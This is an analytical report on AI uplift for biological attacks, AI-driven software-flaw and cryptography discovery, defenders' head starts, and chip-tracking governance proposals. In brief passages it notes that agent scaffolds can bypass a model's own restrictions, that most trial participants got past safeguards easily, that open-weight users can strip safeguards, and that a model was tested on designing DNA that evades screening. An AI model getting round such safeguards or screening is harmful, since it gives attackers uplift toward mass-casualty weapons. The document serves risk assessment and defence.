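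Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at one task in which participants first chose materials and a method, which can be done at a desk, and then did the manual work. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and only 12 of them completed the manual work successfully, which made that work look very hard. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the manual work may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

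Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may have been the most able. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

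Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak barrier in general because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw mainly on their team's own laboratory experience of about 60 years. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But basic skills are of limited use to someone who cannot combine them, and very few people in the trial managed the whole sequence.

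The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, notice mistakes that nobody pointed out, and then produce and spread the biological agent. AI can give advice about these steps, but no trial has measured whether a novice could complete them all with its help.

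### People who already have some training

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. This greatly affects the size of the danger, because the world has about 20 million science and engineering graduates who could afford to attempt an attack.

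Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it.
- A model reaches CB-2 if it can take the place of the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team now needs in order to develop a new kind of weapon.

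Roughly speaking, CB-1 is about how many people could carry out an attack, and CB-2 is about how bad the worst attack could be.

In 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. It has since treated its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, since it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold.

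It is getting harder to judge whether a model has reached the second threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does so for that model.

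To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biological defence to develop attack scenarios with it and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. The model's plans were too optimistic until challenged, some of its figures were guesses, and it kept repeating the same ideas. Users with enough knowledge caught the errors, but others carried them into later work.

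This pattern fits the trials. If a model is often wrong but a trained person can spot its errors, it helps a biologist more than a novice. Trials with novices may therefore understate the danger from trained biologists who want to cause harm.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results for Anthropic's newest model, released in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the model's latest planning exercises, graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of AI releases, agrees that the model probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of the model that does. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for new tests, more exercises with people and independent risk assessments. At present, Anthropic sells the model, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed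 it.

There is also some evidence from real use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so these cases do not establish that anyone was building one. But the users were scientists, the group that the tests suggest AI helps most.

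### Design tools and automated laboratories

Biological design tools matter most for how much harm a single attack could do. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). However, nobody has demonstrated that any of these tools can produce a pathogen able to devastate civilization. A tool can only predict how a new organism will behave. Somebody still has to make the organism and test the prediction, which is difficult to do secretly if the organism is meant to spread between people.

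Operating such design tools used to require an expert, but this is changing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that software built around a general-purpose model can let it make plans, run other programs and act on their output. Such a system can do more than the model alone, and it can sometimes give help that the model's own restrictions would have prevented. A person might then be able to use a design tool by describing a goal in ordinary language. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions, but that those it tested still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

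Automated laboratories could be more important than either kind of software, because they would remove the need to do laboratory work by hand, which advice cannot do. None of the trials tested them, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once people can connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

In the task from the laboratory trial that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. By a rough estimate, better advice alone might have raised that to about 25. If the advice had stayed the same but a machine had done the manual work with 95% reliability, about 28 would have succeeded. With both improvements, 57 would have. Each improvement removes a different obstacle, so together they add far more successes than the sum of their separate gains.

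Automation also gives defenders a chance to intervene, because a company that runs experiments for customers can check who they are and what they ask for, much as DNA suppliers do. That protection would weaken if the automated equipment became cheap enough to buy and use at home.

### What the uplift adds to the risk

Multiplying the figures for each group from Righetti, also one of Hong's co-authors, gives about 0.017 attempts a year by people with the necessary laboratory skill, before allowing for practical obstacles and the police. Biologists with PhDs are by far the smallest group but account for slightly more than half of these attempts, because a larger share of them have the skill and he assumes they are more likely to try.

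Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied novices' success in the core tasks by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplied the share of capable people by 1.32 among everyone except the PhD biologists, the total number of capable attempts would rise by about 15%. At 2.35, the top of the interval, it would rise by about 64%.

If AI and automation instead made everybody in Righetti's groups as capable as a PhD biologist, the total would rise about thirtyfold. If everything else stayed in proportion, his estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people would rise from 0.15% to nearly 5%, and such an epidemic would be more likely than not within twenty years.

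AI could make biological attacks much easier, but the measured effect is small, and mid-2025 models were much closer to that small effect than to the possible one. The 2026 models give better advice, but their effect on people in a laboratory is still unknown. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that trials to measure it are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. The models tested are also likely to be out of date by the time a trial ends.

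### Safeguards as differential development

AI companies can try to help defenders without helping attackers, which is a form of differential development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

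The same biological knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which could help a researcher develop a treatment or give a malicious user significant uplift. At launch the company blocked almost all questions about biology, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* recounts, and users complained that the model refused harmless requests. Anthropic later relaxed the restrictions. Every block that hinders a vaccine researcher slows defence a little, so a crude safeguard can weaken the protection it is meant to provide.

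Earlier safeguards often did not stop people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Anthropic now combines automatic filters with identity checks for people who want fewer restrictions, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. Gounder points out that the company blocked the five suspicious uses though no law required it to. One company's safeguards also cannot restrain someone who uses a different model, particularly one that anyone can download and modify.

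### What AI has done for defenders

The clearest evidence on defence comes from exercises that companies designed to measure danger. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an AI specialist, 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included an expert in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best team without an expert outscored one of the teams with one. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task called it impossible without the model.

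Graders estimated that reproducing the plans teams made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without AI. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the model made planning roughly seven times faster. This is encouraging for defenders, who are short of specialists in any emergency. But a model that lets general biologists stand in for specialists may do the same for attackers, which is why Anthropic runs the exercise. The plans' low feasibility ratings limit their value to defenders as well as attackers.

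Testing in people, manufacturing and approval took up nearly all of the eleven months between the publication of the Covid virus's genome and the first public vaccinations. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine two days after the genome was published, so instantaneous design by AI would have saved less than 1% of that time. Two years after publication, only about half of the world's population had completed a first course. AI may shorten some of the work that follows design, for instance by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, but people's immune systems still take weeks to respond, and factories take time to fill vials.

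AI could make a larger difference by helping people notice an outbreak sooner. If infections double every three days, only about a fifth as many people will have caught the disease if the alarm comes a week earlier. AI is good at sorting through large amounts of data, such as those produced by reading the genetic material in sewage.

DNA screening also has to keep up with AI. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design working DNA that suppliers' screening would miss. The model met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic doubts that passing or failing the test predicts whether a real attempt would succeed, and it plans to stop using the test. At most, the result suggests that screening still hinders a capable model but that defenders need to improve the screening.

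### How much time each side has

AI speeds up thinking for both attackers and defenders, but it leaves both with slow physical work. Defenders have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Attackers can copy a harmful design in seconds, but they also have to make something, and in the laboratory trial more than 90% of the participants could not finish the work in eight weeks.

The attacker's main advantage is choosing when to begin. Someone might spend two years preparing in secret, while defenders start designing a vaccine only after people fall ill. The attacker therefore loses little if preparation takes twice as long as planned, but a similar delay in developing the vaccine may mean it arrives after the epidemic has passed.

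Defences prepared beforehand remove this advantage. People can develop and store vaccines and treatments for known viruses but not for new ones, so a model that crosses CB-2 would hurt defenders in two ways, by making worse weapons possible and by making existing medicines less useful. Respirators and clean indoor air work against both known and new viruses. If the United States had the 30 million respirators that *The Four Pillars* calls for, it would matter much less whether AI had cut an attacker's preparation from a year to a month. How much AI raises the danger of biological attack over the next few years may therefore depend as much on purchases of fairly simple equipment as on AI itself.

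### Which description fits

AI has not yet created a Type-1 vulnerability in biology. Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths from a successful attack is far short of civilizational devastation. Even the thirtyfold increase would make terrible epidemics common, but devastation would remain unlikely unless the attacks also became far deadlier. Tests so far suggest that AI cannot replace the experts needed to make attacks that deadly, although Anthropic finds this harder to judge than it used to.

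The most plausible prospect is a temporary gap in protection, because AI companies improve their models every few months while governments take years to fill stockpiles and improve buildings. A smaller gap may already be opening for attacks with known viruses, which could kill millions of people without devastating civilization.

There is little evidence that attackers will have a lasting advantage, at least with airborne diseases that infect people, because physical barriers can work against any pathogen. Mirror bacteria might be an exception. This judgement applies only to the coming years, because trials of today's models cannot establish what will be possible at technological maturity.

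Several results would change the assessment:

- **A new laboratory trial with 2026 models.** If about 25% of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 7% without it, a trial of the same size would very probably detect the difference, and the number of capable people would be growing quickly. To detect a mere doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group.
- **A similar trial with science graduates.** If they gained much more than novices, existing estimates of the danger would be too low.
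- **A novice who gets an automated laboratory to do the whole harmless sequence.** Manual skill would then no longer offer much protection.
- **A model that independent experts rate as equal to a world-leading specialist in developing new agents.** Together with any of the results above, this would be strong evidence that a Type-1 vulnerability was close.
- **A successful defence exercise.** If a country could detect an unfamiliar but harmless test organism within days, equip its essential workers and keep its services running, the gap would be closing, even if attackers' models continued to improve.

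## How long defenders keep a head start when AI capabilities spread

Computer security is the clearest current test of whether a head start for defenders can work against AI-assisted attackers. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so much depends on who gets it first.

A company that has trained such a model can give it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can find and fix flaws in their code and send users the corrected version. Later, a rival company trains an equally capable model, or somebody releases an open-weight one, which anyone can download, run and modify. Attackers can then search the same software, but they should find fewer flaws.

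A head start helps only if defenders finish the repairs before the capability spreads. They have to find each flaw, check that it is real, write a fix and get users to install it. If those steps take one, three, two and six months, defenders need a year. If attackers get an equally good model after eight months, some users remain exposed for four months, even though AI found the flaws quickly.

### Adaptation buffers

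In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone else. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models against theft and building safeguards into them.

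Toner thinks such controls cannot work for long. The best model in the world costs more to train each year, so few companies can build it and a government can watch them. But once somebody reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government would have to watch more people every year to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, out of the wrong hands.

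She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land could extract enough from the soil. That is a slow version of Bostrom's easy nukes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that the real controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even though enriched uranium was a bottleneck.

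*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that it becomes harder to control which AI systems exist as the number of developers grows, so societies should also work on reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

Toner sees value in some delay, such as the months or years that now pass before an open equivalent of a leading model appears, because it lengthens the buffer. She also wants better forecasts so that people can start preparing sooner. Much of the preparation, such as training power company staff or planning how to recover from a large attack, need not involve AI. But the buffer can end without warning. Someone might discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, and nobody can recall those models.

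### Giving the model to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It instead gave the model to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

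Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers have fixed both.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that developers had not yet repaired. Each hash is a short code computed from a description of the flaw, and nobody can work out the description from the code. Once Anthropic publishes the full description, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This lets the company prove what it knew at the time without revealing the details to attackers before then.

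Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company invited about 150 more organizations to join the project in June. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

OpenAI has adopted a similar policy. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, the company announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities first. The two companies' tests are not directly comparable, but Anthropic's partners evidently did not have long before a second company built a model in the same class.

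### Counting flaws and repairs

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The first number is a poor measure of danger. It counts flaws that people have reported and often already repaired, so a large total may mean that defenders are working harder. It also omits every flaw that an attacker has found and kept secret.

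The share of flaws exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but because the total has doubled, the number exploited has risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 this year. Attackers may therefore be keeping pace with the growth in discoveries. The share includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers may yet use flaws recorded in recent weeks. It also gives equal weight to a flaw that let one criminal into one small company and a flaw that shut down a hundred hospitals.

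Repairs are harder to count. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck sorted its 7,349 public entries:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
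| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers, often volunteers, look after open-source programs. Anthropic had marked as fixed only about 4% of the 5,083 flaws that it had reported to them and still counted as valid. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that in the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes.

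The true number of repairs is probably higher than the 217 that Anthropic had marked fixed. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, and developers usually publish such an entry when a correction is ready. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly corrects it, the repair never appears in the ledger. But even 442 repairs would be less than a tenth of the flaws Anthropic has reported, so a large backlog remains.

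Attackers have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. At the usual rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Garrity infers from this that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, but the count is equally consistent with developers having fixed them in time, as the project intended.

Garrity argues that there are so many duplicates because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will find and fix the same flaw. If he is right, separate searchers often find the same flaws, and attackers with a good model would find them too. That makes each repair more valuable, and it makes it more dangerous to leave a finding in the queue for another month.

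### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

Language models now find software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. In six months, the company found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff could check only about 6,000. At that rate, checking the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if no new ones arrived.

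Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for them. This shifts the work of checking to maintainers but doesn't reduce it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and he had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings turn out to be real. One program is too small a sample to overturn that figure, but a maintainer who spends most of a week on false alarms has less time for repairs.

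After a maintainer writes a fix, users still have to install it. The ratings company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the meantime, a published fix can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

An attacker also needs only one way in. If a program has 100 serious flaws and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one within a year, they are virtually certain to find at least one. Their chance is still 65% if defenders repair 90 of the flaws, and it falls to 10% if defenders repair 99. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few repairs, which a maintainer with a long queue may never reach.

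A program contains a limited number of flaws, so if developers stop adding new ones, defenders with good models could in principle find nearly all of them. Better models would then help attackers very little. Anthropic hopes for such a lasting advantage, partly because AI may also write safer code. The figures for 2026 show many reports and few repairs, but they neither confirm nor refute that hope, because a large clean-up would also begin that way.

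### How quickly the lead runs out

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the strongest public models. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that defenders have a "limited window", which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes as a matter of months. Some of the signatories sell security products and may benefit from the warning, but the estimate is consistent with how far open-weight models lag behind.

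An open-weight model's lag in hacking can differ from its lag in general ability. The model might be six months behind on average but further behind at attacks that take many steps, or it might catch up early in one area because its developers concentrated on it. When it catches up, its users can remove any safeguards.

Prices give another way to estimate the lead. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. After t years the cost is

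$1,000,000 / 13^t.

A group that could spend $100,000 would have to wait about eleven months, and one with $10,000 a little under two years. If prices kept falling at this rate, a measure that made misuse ten times as expensive would therefore give defenders only about eleven more months.

Costs also fall much faster on some tasks than on others. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

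Benchmark prices are only a proxy for the cost of an attack. Test questions have known answers and wrong answers do no damage, while a failed attack can alert the victim or the police. Most attacks also need things that AI does not make cheaper. If an attack costs $1 million and AI accounts for half of that, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total only to about $540,000, and cheaper AI alone can't bring it below $500,000.

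The proxy can also understate the danger, because once one person has written a working attack program, others can copy it for free. But as developers repair the easy flaws in software, an attacker needs a better model to find any at all, so last year's model may be cheap but useless. Toner's argument about fixed capabilities therefore applies best where defenders have not changed anything.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

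In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses that can't be fixed by correcting a few lines of code. Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers set up a private connection without first sharing a secret. It relies on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve. If somebody finds a shortcut to solving one of them, every system that relies on that problem has to switch to another method.

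There had been some warning. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argued that AI might break public-key encryption itself.

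In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They had promptly told the US government and do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the affected methods. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies had said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while urging industry to upgrade quickly.

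Outsiders have had to guess the rest, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that somebody had broken P-256, a very common cryptographic method based on elliptic curves, though cryptographers may call a method broken long before anyone can use the attack. The programmer Filippo Valsorda came to suspect something similar after looking at which methods the NSA most wanted replaced. His inference is a modern case of Szilard's problem, because officials can hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at where the weakness is.

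A replacement already exists. Cryptographers have spent years developing post-quantum methods, which should resist future quantum computers. According to the two companies, these methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the new weaknesses. A defence prepared against quantum computers also turned out to work against a danger that cryptographers had not foreseen.

That defence may not be perfect either. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards, and said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser notes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems. The US standards agency, NIST, says it remains confident in the standards.

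Switching to quantum-resistant encryption is the slow part. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government has brought forward its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims for 2029. Some equipment cannot accept an update, so its owners will have to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but most organizations have less money and expertise. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, on the scale of the one before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing, could itself cause important systems to fail.

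The head start could easily be shorter than that. Suppose finding a weakness took $10 million of AI work, and the price fell at the benchmark rate. Finding it again would cost about $59,000 after two years and $350 after four, around the end of 2030. The cost of a mathematical discovery may not follow benchmark prices at all, since a later model might miss the idea or find a better one immediately. But it is risky to depend on nobody else finding the weakness for four years.

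Finishing the switch in time would still not protect old messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA advisory warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose that a hospital switches in 2030, that attackers can break the old method from 2031, and that medical records should stay secret for ten years. The hospital has switched a year early, but attackers can still read anything they collected between 2021 and 2030 before its ten years are up. With an ordinary software flaw, by contrast, a fix protects everything that attackers have not already stolen.

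### Whether slower research would help

Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, wants AI companies to disclose dangerous findings carefully but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement, and both have an obvious interest in her conclusion.

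Her argument is strong if adversaries would find the weakness anyway. Suppose adversaries would find it in five years and replacing the method takes four. Defenders who find it today would finish the replacement a year before adversaries find the weakness, but if they paused for two years first, they would finish a year after.

Defenders keep their head start only as long as the discovery stays with them. If adversaries learn of the weakness through theft or careless hints after two years, finding it today gives defenders a two-year head start. The head start would also be limited if the research mainly improved models that adversaries later obtained. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. These precautions are compatible with Goldwasser's recommendations,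 since she distinguishes being careful about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself.

The cryptographer Matthew Green saw the timing as lucky. In a passage from July that Willison (2026) quotes, he observes that the world is already changing its public-key methods, so AI can test the new ones before everyone depends on them. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all of the hard problems that such methods rely on. Defenders would then have nothing to switch to, and destruction would have a permanent advantage of the kind Bostrom describes, at least in this part of computer security.

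Checking AI results also takes time. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running it, as with HAWK. A small improvement to an attack on a strong cipher is much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

### From software to biology and physical weapons

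Software is unusually favourable to defenders. A company can send a correction to millions of machines in a day at almost no extra cost. Defenders can attack their own systems thousands of times without hurting anybody, and when they find a flaw, they usually also learn what to change. A biologist who discovers how to make a virus deadlier learns much less about how to stop it, and nobody can make a population immune overnight.

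| Danger | What defenders have to do | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | Correct the code and install it | Days to months |
| Weakness in a common cipher | Replace it in software and equipment everywhere | Years |
| New virus | Develop, make and deliver a vaccine | 11 months to the first Covid vaccinations, about two years to reach half the world |
| Nuclear explosion in a city | Nothing known would protect the city | May be impossible |

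Failed defences also do less damage in software. Anthropic puts the yearly cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion, which is less than half a percent of world output and far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, so a defence that stops nine attacks in ten is worth having, but the same success rate would be far too low against a virus that could kill billions. An attack that shut down electricity across a continent for months would come closer to Bostrom's threshold, but the 2026 figures don't measure how likely that is.

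Toner's strategy still makes sense for biology, as long as people use the time to build physical defences. She suggests measures such as DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for one danger, that of models helping novices create known pathogens. Yet American DNA screening is still partial, and nobody has met the respirator target in *The Four Pillars*. The small uplift Hong and colleagues measured with mid-2025 models suggests this buffer has been longer than she feared, though governments have not used it very well.

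Nuclear weapons are different because a better AI model may explain how to design a bomb but cannot supply the enriched uranium. If somebody invented a weapon that needed no scarce material and had no defence, defenders who got the design a year early still could not use that time to build protection against it.

Several buffers may also run out at the same time. Toner writes that she does not much like humanity's chances if very fast progress brings several new threats within a few years. Computer security already has a mild form of this problem. Organizations that are behind on installing routine patches now also have to replace their cryptography, and often the same engineers must do both.

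## What preventive policing and global governance would mean for AI

For AI, preventive policing means knowing who trains dangerous models, who holds copies and who uses them. Global governance means limits on AI development that bind rival states, including any state that expects to win an AI race.

The policing consists of three tasks, and each depends on a tool that can fail:

| Task | Main tool | When the tool fails |
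|---|---|---|
| Find out who is training a dangerous model | Tracking specialized chips | Training needs only a few chips, or ordinary ones |
| Keep copies away from dangerous people | Security around the model's weights | Somebody steals or publishes the weights |
| Find out who uses the model, and for what | Identity checks by the company that runs it | People can run their own copy |

Identity checks, which Anthropic already uses for people who want fewer restrictions, work only while users have to go through the company. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without permission. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judged that AI companies were far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

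Security can also hinder global governance. The measures that keep model weights away from terrorists may hide a country's AI projects from its rivals, who might then assume that those projects are a threat.

### Chips as the scarce material

Nuclear controls have relied on scarce materials, and for now training a leading AI model also requires a scarce input, many thousands of specialized chips. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note that chips in such numbers are easy to detect and count, and that very few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because secret data centres would be difficult to find.

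*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies on this scarcity. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models well behind the current leaders.

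Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

This limit fits the ban reasonably well. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the monitored threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the banned one. A small group could therefore break the rules on approval without anyone noticing, but would struggle to train a large model.

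Preventive policing of AI would involve monitoring data centres, chip factories and AI researchers, but not most people. Bostrom warned that stronger domestic policing could worsen conflict between states, but he also thought it conceivable that better surveillance could help them verify arms-reduction treaties. Chip tracking might do this, because records that help police catch smugglers could also help a rival government check compliance with a treaty.

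### What happens when chips stop being scarce

As Toner argued, it keeps getting cheaper to reach a given level of AI ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. It would fall below the draft treaty's thresholds after these times:

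| Yearly fall in computation needed | Below the banned level | Below the monitored level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up, but if a single gaming chip were eventually enough, the system would begin to resemble the High-tech Panopticon. *The Closing Window* concludes that controlling AI through computation would probably not be feasible by then.

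To slow this process, the draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Slowing the yearly improvement from 10-fold to 3-fold would roughly double the times in the table. But ideas are much harder to police than chips, because a researcher needs chips to test a better training method but not to think of one or tell a colleague about it.

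People can also make a model more dangerous without training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do this:

- They can give an existing model more computation when they run it, so that it reasons for longer or tries many answers.
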